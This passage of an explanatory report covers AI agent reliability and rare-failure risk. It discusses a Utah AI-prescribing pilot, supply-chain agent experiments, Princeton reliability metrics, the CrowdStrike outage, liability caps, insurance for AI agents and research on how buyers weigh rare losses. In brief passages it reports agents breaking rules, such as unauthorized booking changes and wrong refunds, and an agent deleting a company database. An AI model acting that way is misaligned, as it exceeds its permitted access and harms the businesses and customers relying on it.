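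Sampling also finds rare errors slowly. Suppose Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals a month and one renewal each month contains a severe error. Doctors who check a random 5% will find such an error about once every 20 months, but the pilot lasts only 12. They could check a larger share of blood thinner renewals and a smaller share of vitamin renewals, which are also on the list, without adding work.

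Utah therefore limits Nolla's risk mainly by restricting what the AI may prescribe. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement is not an endorsement, and it bars Nolla from implying one in its advertising. The advertising restriction is useful because buyers elsewhere could easily mistake permission to run a pilot for proof of safety.

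*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah's pilots also included Legion and August AI by October 2026. Each new kind of drug or decision needs its own estimate of how much harm a failure would cause, and error-free results from acne patients wouldn't apply to psychiatric patients.

### A supply chain run 30 times

Researchers can easily run a software agent through exactly the same situation many times. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) did this with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time, and deliveries usually take two weeks.

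Human players often overreact. When a retailer runs short, it orders extra. The wholesaler sees a jump in demand and orders even more, and by the time the stock arrives, nobody needs it. The bullwhip effect is this growth in order swings from one company to the next.

The researchers replaced all four players with AI agents. In the best setup, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, the agents' average costs over 30 runs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams, which included more than 100 Georgia Tech students from 12 classes. Earlier research has found that students and experienced managers perform similarly in the game, which makes the comparison more useful.

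An average saving of 80% would make an excellent advertised figure, but it wouldn't show how much spending varies from game to game. Suppose student teams spend $5,000 a game and agents average $1,000 over 30 games. The agents might spend about $1,000 every time, or they might spend $500 in 29 games and $15,500 in the other, about three times as much as the students. The difference would matter to a company that runs its supply chain once, with real money.

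Long and colleagues found that agents without extra training could perform well on average but occasionally place orders that led to very high costs. Among older models that didn't share information, total costs varied by 13% to 46% of the mean across identical runs. Those models also performed poorly on average, so their averages didn't hide the risk. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Moving from an older Llama model to Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%, but Maverick's results remained unstable.

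The instability persisted when the researchers held customer demand fixed, so it came from the agents' own decisions. It grew along the supply chain and over time, because one unusual order changed everyone's stock in the following weeks. Asking the model repeatedly and combining its answers didn't eliminate the problem, because the bad orders came from weaknesses in how the model made decisions as well as from random errors.

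Two remedies worked better. Further training with rewards based on the whole chain's costs gave the largest improvement. The other remedy was to limit what an agent could order, for example with a fixed budget. A budget prevents an agent that overreacts from placing an enormous order, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgment. Like Nolla's drug list, it limits the damage from a mistake and works even if nobody knows how often mistakes happen.

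Thirty runs are enough to reveal large variation but too few to rule out a rare disaster. If all 30 go well, the upper limit on the chance of a disastrous game is still about 10%. Researchers could lower that limit by running the simulation thousands of times, which would take more computing. The result would apply only to the simulated supply chain, which has no supplier bankruptcies or port closures.

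### Princeton's reliability tests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer models are becoming more reliable as well as more accurate. The Princeton researchers drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They measured four dimensions of reliability with 12 metrics:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
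- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as by changing a booking without permission, and how serious the violations are.

For consistency of results, they ran each task five times. If p is the share of successful runs, the score for the task is:

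(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. By design, the score doesn't measure whether the agent is good at the task, because a company can plan around an agent that always fails at a task by giving that task to a person.

Predictability has two parts that buyers could easily confuse. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks a person should check, because it is the same for successes and failures. A company that wants an agent to hand over only its doubtful cases needs one whose confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails, which the researchers call discrimination.

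The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Removing the faulty tasks improved nearly all models' scores for predictability and safety, so faulty tasks can make an agent look less reliable than it is.

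Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Even recent models often failed at a task they had solved in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

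Not every measure lagged, since newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. The most common violations in customer service were wrong charges and refunds, which matters to companies that let agents handle money.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as one minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm 1% of the time would otherwise look good. The safety score has a similar weakness, because it gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of only 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and one with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. If a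 low-severity violation costs $10 and a high-severity one costs $5 million, the second agent's expected loss is 125,000 times as high.

The sample is also too small to measure rare failures. Even if none of the 130 attempts (five runs of 26 tasks) contained a severe violation, the upper limit on the rate of such violations would still be 2.3%, and repeating the same tasks gives less information than 130 different ones would. The tests measure everyday unreliability, which may be a warning sign of rarer and worse failures, but the study doesn't establish how closely the two are related.

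The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do, that a different setup around the same models could change the results, and that they relied on an AI model to judge violations. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The recent progress in calibration and rule-following may have continued, so current models may not have the same weaknesses, but buyers shouldn't infer that from a higher accuracy score.

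Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work on live systems, and retest it regularly to catch any decline. More autonomous agents should meet stricter requirements. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

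## Who pays for a rare failure: the CrowdStrike outage and insurance for AI agents

A normal trial can't show how often an agent will cause a disaster, so a buyer also needs to know who pays when one happens. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a useful case because it was rare and very expensive, and there are now more than two years of evidence on what buyers did next.

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor is not an AI agent, but it has deep access to the operating system, and CrowdStrike could change what it looked for without asking the customer. The company also marketed speed through its "1-10-60 rule", under which security teams should detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within 10 and contain it within 60.

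### How one update crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. CrowdStrike put new versions of the program through automated and manual tests, then ran them on its own computers and those of early adopters before general release. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released Rapid Response Content, the settings that determine which suspicious behavior the sensor looks for, faster. After an automated check, it sent new settings to customers without a staged release, including to those who had chosen to stay on an older version.

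In March 2024, CrowdStrike stress-tested a new type of these settings and released the first set. Three more sets followed in April and worked as expected. On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, it released another two. One contained faulty data, which the checker missed because of a bug. When sensors loaded the data, they read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. By then, the update had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a complaint by Delta Air Lines quoted in giga.law's *Delta Air Lines Sues CrowdStrike for 'Catastrophic' Software Update* (2024). Withdrawing it didn't repair those computers. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the release, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

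CrowdStrike gave three reasons for having trusted the update: the March stress test, the automated checker and the success of four earlier releases. Four successes are very weak evidence, because even if each release had a 53% chance of failing, four in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. CrowdStrike had a much longer record with other kinds of settings, but that couldn't show that the checker would catch a kind of error that hadn't come up before.

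A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the bug. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The delay would probably have done little harm, because these settings were meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Waiting does more harm when the settings are meant to stop an attack in progress.

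By August 6, CrowdStrike had added tests, release stages and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). It had also promised customers more control over when and where they receive such updates.

### What the outage cost and who paid

The 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion directly from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, estimated an average loss of $143 million for airlines and $6 million for manufacturers. Its overall average of $44 million implies that about 120 of the companies lost money. Healthcare companies had the largest combined loss, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix published its estimate five days after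 the outage, before most companies could have added up their losses, and left out smaller companies and those outside the US.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the loss, leaving the companies to pay at least $4.3 billion. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk analysis firm CyberCube also expected the vast majority of the damage to be uninsured. Many large companies had policies with low limits and high retentions (the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything). A company that lost $44 million under a policy with a $10 million retention and a $5 million limit would recover $5 million, or 11%.

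Having a policy doesn't guarantee a payment. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court that it owed nothing for the outage because third parties had already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

CrowdStrike paid a small part of the total. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, lists $178 million in outage-related expenses through January 2026, after insurance. The company added $18 million in the next quarter. The two amounts total less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate, though they exclude the discounts CrowdStrike gave customers. CrowdStrike also offered settlements to some customers, but described the amount as immaterial and expected its insurance to cover all of it.

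Delta claims one of the largest losses. It canceled about 7,000 flights and says the outage cost it more than $500 million. A lawyer for CrowdStrike put CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike and Delta Fight Over Who’s to Blame*. If both figures are right, Delta bears at least 98% of the loss.

Kolochenko, an expert, told Security Management that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or cap these damages, so a customer that wins in court may spend more on the case than it recovers.

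In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its lawsuit against CrowdStrike (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge ruled that this and other allegations were enough to state a claim for gross negligence, but hasn't decided whether they are true (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*).

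The gross negligence claim matters because courts often won't apply a contract's liability cap to gross negligence. ch-aviation reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer still expected Georgia law to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars". CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, blaming the airline for the number of cancellations and delays. In its report for the quarter ending April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

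Passengers have had less success. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit in May 2026. According to CrowdStrike, the trial court had relied on a federal law that blocks state-law claims about airline services, even when those claims are against an airline's software supplier.

### Why customers stayed

CrowdStrike reported gross retention of over 97% for the quarter ending in October 2024, the first full quarter after the outage. Gross retention is the share of revenue from existing subscriptions that a company keeps, without counting extra sales to the same customers.

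The 97% retention rate came too early to show much about customers' choices. CrowdStrike's contracts typically last one to three years, and customers can't cancel most of them without cause. If all contracts last two years and their end dates are evenly spread, only about 14% came up for renewal between the outage and the end of October. If the retention rate covers the previous 12 months and those contracts accounted for the entire 3% loss, about a fifth of the customers who were free to leave did so. This is an extreme case, because some customers leave in any year, but it is consistent with the reported rate.

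Later results make it unlikely that many customers left. In November 2026, CrowdStrike reported quarterly revenue 28% higher than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). By then, most contracts of two years or less that were in force during the outage had come up for renewal. Revenue also includes sales to new customers and sales by companies CrowdStrike has bought, so its growth doesn't measure retention. CrowdStrike described its retention as strong in mid-2026 but gave no percentage in its announcement.

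Compensation probably helped CrowdStrike keep customers. CrowdStrike offered them packages with discounts, additional products, flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the packages led to longer deals and wider use of CrowdStrike's products. Longer subscriptions also postpone the decision to leave, so some customers may not have faced it yet.

Even a customer who takes the risk seriously may reasonably stay with CrowdStrike because switching is expensive. Suppose another outage would cost a company $44 million, and the company estimates the yearly chance at 1 in 50 with CrowdStrike and 1 in 100 with a rival. Switching would then reduce its expected loss by $440,000 a year. If replacing the software on every computer and retraining staff costs $2 million, switching takes about four and a half years to pay for itself. For an airline that would lose $143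 million, with the same odds and switching cost, it takes less than a year and a half. On these invented numbers, switching makes sense for airlines but not for most other companies.

CrowdStrike's fixes to its release process strengthen the case for staying with the company. A customer can't recover its past losses by leaving, and a vendor that now releases updates in stages may be safer than a rival that doesn't. But customers had only CrowdStrike's description of the new process and a growing number of uneventful updates, and similar evidence had been misleading in July 2024.

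Buyers may also have given the outage little weight because it was rare, although CrowdStrike did report longer sales cycles and delayed purchasing decisions. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the others.

The update reached only computers that were online during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. The company could compare renewals at customers whose computers were online with renewals at similar customers whose computers were offline. Both groups learned the same thing about the software's risk. If mainly the customers whose computers crashed left, buyers would seem to respond more to their own losses than to the risk itself.

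### How a liability cap divides gains and losses

Contracts for AI agents contain similar limits. Intercom, OpenAI and Anthropic have used standard business terms that generally cap liability at a year's fees, though large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit. Utah's agreement with Nolla is an exception because it bars such disclaimers.

The effect of a cap is easy to see in the invented example of an agent that does 100,000 tasks a year, saves $400,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance per task of causing a $5 million loss. Suppose the vendor charges $100,000 a year and caps its liability at the same amount:

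| | Year with no failure | Year with one failure | Average over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | +$300,000 | −$4,600,000 | −$190,000 |
| Vendor, before its own costs | +$100,000 | $0 | +$90,000 |

The customer pays 98% of the cost of each failure. In about nine years out of ten, it gains $300,000, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that gain. Averaged over many years, the customer loses money while the vendor makes a profit, so the vendor has little financial reason to make the agent safer.

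A cap on the vendor's liability also makes the price less informative. If the vendor had to pay for every failure in full, it would expect to pay $500,000 a year and would have to charge more than that. No customer would pay that much for an agent that saves $400,000, so the price alone would show that the agent wasn't worth buying. With the cap, the vendor can sell it for $100,000, which doesn't reflect the full expected losses.

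But caps can keep one large claim from bankrupting a small vendor, and they give customers more reason to be careful. That matters because a vendor can't see whether a customer keeps working backups or gives the agent more access than it needs. CrowdStrike makes a related argument in its dispute with Delta, claiming that the airline's outdated computer systems slowed its recovery. A higher cap that still leaves the customer with part of the loss would give both sides a reason to prevent failures.

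Some vendors accept responsibility for security breaches. CrowdStrike gives customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty that covers certain costs if an attacker breaches their systems, and it has bought insurance against those payouts. The warranty supports the product's main promise, to stop attackers, but the July outage involved no attacker.

### Insurance for AI agents in 2026

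A customer can try to pass the remaining loss to an insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of this market, but many of its authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers and brokers earn more if companies buy AI insurance, and developers benefit if insurance makes customers more willing to use agents. Some of the authors are academics, and not all the authors endorse every claim.

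These interests are most visible in AIUC's estimate that a lack of insurance could cost the US economy $200 billion over ten years. AIUC started from an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's effect on growth, which uses a readiness score of 0.77 for the US. It then calculated how much the forecast would differ between scores of 0.71 and 0.79. AIUC chose those two scores, so the estimate doesn't measure what insurance contributes.

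Most insurance against agents' mistakes is "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes them. Trout and colleagues report that silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk as of March 2026, mainly in policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability. A company whose agent deletes a customer's records may learn only afterwards whether its cyber policy covers the loss.

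Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to almost any use of AI. Trout and colleagues consider exclusions prudent because insurers never priced the risk of agents into older policies, but warn that the exclusions leave customers without protection.

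A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can pay when a model performs much worse than in an initial assessment. AIUC bases its insurance on an audit and tests against its own standard, AIUC-1.

The condition that triggers payment matters as much as the limit. Suppose a model scores 95% in its initial assessment and a policy pays if performance falls below 90%. One disastrous error in a million tasks leaves the score at 95%, so a policy with only this condition wouldn't cover it. Such a policy protects a buyer against a gradual decline in the agent's performance, which the buyer can also detect by tracking the average.

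Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents before selling a policy and repeatedly afterwards. They recommend performance evaluations, red teaming (paying people to try to make the agent misbehave) and, for some systems, deliberately breaking components to see how the agent responds. Insurers would use the scores to help set premiums, which would give customers a financial reason to add safeguards. Malpractice insurers gave anesthesiologists a similar incentive by cutting premiums 15% to 25% for those who adopted safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate of patients under anesthesia fell by about 90%, though better equipment and drugs may also have contributed.

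### One fault and many claims

Even a good insurance policy might not cover an event like the CrowdStrike outage. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as losses from the failure of an AI model that many customers share. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of customers at once.

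Insurers fear such losses because they have to hold more money in reserve to cover them. Suppose an insurer's 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay $18 million or less in about 99 years out of 100. If all the failures share a cause, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs more than 50 times as much in reserve and has to charge customers for holding it.

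Trout and colleagues estimate that the CrowdStrike outage cost the US tens of billions of dollars, well above Parametrix's narrower estimate. They think private insurers could provide limited coverage for AI disasters of up to about $50 billion, but that covering larger ones would require governments or new institutions.

Each company may therefore be acting reasonably when it leaves the losses from a shared failure to someone else. The vendor caps its liability, the insurer excludes the vendor's model from coverage, and the customer remains responsible for a loss it could do little to prevent.

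### Why premiums are a weak signal of risk

A buyer should in principle be able to judge how risky an agent is from its insurance premium, because the insurer loses money if it sets the price too low. That works for car insurance, where insurers see enough accidents every year to correct their prices.

Catastrophic failures by agents are too rare for insurers to set prices from claims data. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for a year against a $5 million loss and receives no claims. By the rule of three, each company's chance of a loss that year could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so the expected loss per policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to $15,000. One insurer could charge $2,000 and another $20,000, and neither could use the claims data to show that the other's price was wrong.

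Ten years of data would narrow the range, but the early claims would concern agents no longer in use. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. Customers also change their agents' permissions between renewals, so a premium can be out of date before the policy ends.

Incident counts don't solve the problem. AIUC estimates that from 2023 to 2025, reported AI incidents doubled each year while use grew to 4.5 times its previous level each year. The number of incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over two years:

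(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but they see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. If the average incident cost five times as much at the end of the period as at the beginning, the expected loss per unit of use would have stayed the same despite 80% fewer incidents.

The premium for a silent policy contains even less information. If an insurer doesn't ask about agents, a company pays the same whether its agent drafts emails or can delete its customer database. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only about one in five businesses in Deloitte's survey had mature governance for agents. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and underwriters may have turned away the worst-managed companies, but the gap suggests that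 some premiums are too low. A high premium can reflect a dangerous agent, but it can also reflect the insurer's uncertainty or the cost of its reserves.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk even when data is scarce. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers priced nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy as early as the 1970s, when very few had happened. Engineers could study how a reactor might fail without waiting for an accident. But a reactor design stays in use for decades, while an agent's model may change several times a year, so insurers would have to repeat the analysis far more often for agents.

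A company can learn more from an insurer by asking for two quotes, one for an agent that can only read live systems and one for an agent that can also change them. If the insurer charges the same for both, its price probably doesn't account for the agent's autonomy. If it charges more for the second agent or refuses to cover it, the company has an outside opinion on what permission to make changes could cost.

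## Whether buyers discount rare failures: experiments and surveys

Most buyers of AI agents decide without an insurer's quote that would put a price on rare failures. They try an agent for a few weeks, see how much time it saves and notice whether anything breaks. Psychologists have studied how people choose after learning about a risk this way, and economists have studied what employees do when their employer measures only part of their job. Both bodies of research suggest that buyers will do too little about rare failures, but other experiments suggest the opposite.

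### Choosing after a small sample

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw only two buttons. Clicking a button showed a random outcome from one of the gambles, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

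In one of the six problems, students had to choose between these options:

- a certain loss of 3 points
- a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing

The gamble loses an average of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points, so the certain loss is slightly better. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by clicking. A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to pay for human review of an agent's work. Review adds a small cost to every task, but without it the company usually loses nothing and occasionally loses a lot.

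Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the clicking students gave rare outcomes too little weight. Only 25 students in each group saw each problem, but five of the six differences were statistically significant.

Small samples explain much of the result. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. The chance of never seeing a 10% outcome in seven clicks is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Across all problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest.

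*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) confirmed the gap in combined data on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Reliance on small samples was the largest cause, but a gap remained even when people's samples closely matched the true odds.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people seem to neglect rare outcomes. Some argue that people give full weight, or even too much, to the rare outcomes they see, but small samples contain too few of them. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews evidence that small samples are only part of the explanation. Raising the number of clicks to 50 or 100 reduced the gap without eliminating it. In another type of experiment, people made 100 paid choices and saw after each one what both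 options would have paid, yet rare outcomes still had too little influence. In a contest to predict such choices, the leading models assumed that people recall only about five past experiences with each option.

The disagreement matters less for an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, because almost no trial will include one. The lowest probability in the 2004 experiment was 2.5%, and the students could lose at most 64 cents on a single choice. A company can also ask its engineers what might go wrong, while the students could learn about the risks only by clicking.

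### What a clean trial should change

A buyer can calculate how much extra confidence a clean trial justifies.

Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure per task, or safe, with a chance of 1 in 10 million. If a failure costs $5 million, the expected loss is $50 a task for the dangerous agent and 50 cents for the safe one, an average of $25.25. The buyer then runs a trial of 10,000 tasks and sees no failure. The chance of such a result is 90.5% with the dangerous agent and 99.9% with the safe one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is dangerous is now:

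(0.5 × 0.905) / (0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.475

The trial reduces that probability from 50% to 47.5% and the expected loss from $25.25 to about $24 a task. A buyer who reasons this way still rejects an agent that saves $4, while one who counts only the failures in the trial puts the expected loss at zero and buys the agent.

Companies often extend autonomy in steps, and the same problem arises at each step. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to analyze 138 conference talks by people who build agents. It found that teams increasingly started with simple tasks and gradually expanded autonomy while testing and collecting feedback. This is a good way to find common failures before they do much harm. But if a company expands autonomy after each clean stage of 10,000 tasks, the dangerous agent has a 61% chance of getting through five stages.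 The company would then give full autonomy to an agent that loses an average of $46 a task.

Even a large record can contain few examples of unusual decisions. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, examined how a multinational company handled 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. They grouped the decisions by the next step and details such as the value of the purchase and whether a person or software was acting. About 12.5% of decisions belonged to groups with fewer than 1,000 examples. By the rule of three, even a perfect record in such a group can't show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

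### Paying a manager for speed

A manager may understand the risk of a disaster and still have a financial reason to neglect it. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays for the measured task, the employee shifts effort towards it.

In a simple version, a manager has H hours a year to spend on an agent. The manager spends s hours making its responses faster and c hours checking its permissions, backups and handling of unusual cases:

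s + c = H

Each hour spent on speed is worth g dollars to the company, which measures response time and pays the manager a share b of the gain:

bonus = b × g × s

The bonus rises with s and doesn't depend on c, so a manager who cares only about the bonus spends every hour on speed. The company, however, wants the largest value of:

g × s − L(c)

L(c) is the expected yearly loss from failures, which falls as the manager checks more. Another hour of checking is worthwhile for the company if it prevents more than g dollars of expected loss.

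Suppose a manager has 100 hours, each hour spent on speed is worth $1,000 to the company, and the manager's bonus is 5% of that value. The expected loss is $500,000 a year without checks and $100,000 with 20 hours of checks. Those 20 hours cost the company $20,000 in speed and save it $400,000 in expected losses, but they reduce the manager's bonus by $1,000.

The company could penalize the manager after a failure. When each failure costs $5 million, the checks reduce the chance of at least one failure in a year from about 9.5% to 2%. The penalty would have to exceed $1,000 / 0.075, or about $13,300, to make the checks worthwhile for the manager. But a manager who ran the checks would still have a 2% chance of paying it, and one who skipped them might leave before a failure happened.

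Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can work better than a bonus when employees will do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work without one, because a bonus for measured work draws them away from it. Employers can also assign measured and unmeasured work to different people. For example, one team could be responsible for the agent's speed and another for its permissions.

This is a theory of incentives, not evidence of how buyers behave. Klarna's experience fits the theory, since its chief executive said the company had given cost too much weight when organizing customer service. Amazon's targets for faster releases could create the same incentive, though no published evidence connects them to the access its engineers gave agents.

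Managers also worry about their careers. A manager who expects to lose a $150,000 job after a disaster already faces more than ten times the required penalty, and might choose more checking than the company needs. The model predicts neglect only if managers expect to escape most of the blame.

### Evidence that people overreact to rare failures

The students who read the odds in the 2004 experiment behaved as prospect theory predicts. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this theory of risky choice in 1979. In it, people multiply the value they place on each outcome by a decision weight, which is usually higher than the probability when the outcome is unlikely. Their 1992 version uses this formula for losses, with p as the probability and w(p) as the weight:

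w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

People give a 10% chance a weight of about 17%, which helps explain why most readers accepted the certain loss of 3 points. This overweighting also helps explain why people buy insurance against unlikely damage.

For a chance of one in 10 million, the formula gives a weight of about 1 in 68,000. A buyer who applied it to a $5 million failure would act as if the expected loss were $74 a task instead of 50 cents, and would reject an agent that in fact gains $3.50 a task. But Kahneman and Tversky fitted the formula to much larger probabilities, and they warned that people may either overweight extremely unlikely events or ignore them, so a buyer might do either with a risk of one in 10 million.

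People can also overreact to mistakes they see. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which participants could rely on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

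Algorithm aversion and the neglect of unseen disasters can occur in the same trial. Suppose one agent makes a $10 mistake in one task out of 100, for an expected loss of 10 cents a task. A second agent has a one-in-a-million chance per task of a $5 million failure, for an expected loss of $5 a task. In a trial of 10,000 tasks, the first agent makes about 100 visible mistakes, while the second has a 99% chance of making none. A buyer who judges by the trial picks the second agent, even though its expected loss is $4.90 a task higher.

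During a trial, a buyer is in much the same position as the students who clicked, because the trial provides outcomes but no odds. After a publicized incident, the buyer is more like the students who read about the gambles, except that a news story about a deleted database describes the loss but rarely how many tasks agents completed safely. The buyer therefore has to guess the probability, and a memorable story may lead to a high guess. If the company's own agent fails, Dietvorst and colleagues' result becomes relevant.

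People in the same company can learn about the risk in different ways. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, and a doctor who has vaccinated many children without seeing one. A director who has just read about the PocketOS deletion is like the parents, and an engineer who has used an agent safely for a year is like the doctor. The director and engineer may disagree about approval rules even if they know the same statistics.

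A written warning may not cancel the effect of a smooth trial. Hertwig and Erev report that people who had both descriptions and experience still chose differently from people who had only descriptions. This could help explain why most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after its outage, although contracts and switching costs are also plausible reasons. Giving too much weight to rare failures could contribute to the gap Anthropic sees between what agents can do and what companies let them do, but so could a well-founded fear of expensive mistakes.

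### How tightly organizations limit their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of practitioners gave productivity as a reason for building agents and 12% gave risk mitigation. The question was about the benefits they wanted, so the answers don't mean that only 12% cared about risk. Practitioners can want an agent to be safe even if they aren't building it to reduce risk.

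The limits practitioners put on their agents suggest considerable caution. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of 20 detailed case studies, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where every change had to pass automated checks before reaching the live system.

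Some limits also reflected how much harm a mistake could do. Teams often released agents to employees first, because errors there had milder consequences, and put tighter restrictions on agents that dealt with customers. One agent that investigated software incidents could write reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. A company that ignored severe failures would have little reason to make these distinctions.

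But teams also limit agents because of everyday mistakes. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, which included reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Limiting the number of steps also does little against a one-step failure such as the PocketOS deletion, which read-only access would have prevented.

The respondents built agents and have more technical knowledge than many buyers. The survey ended in October 2025, before automatic approval became the default in Claude Code, so companies may now allow longer runs. Still, the results are good evidence that organizations don't generally grant autonomy without considering the consequences.

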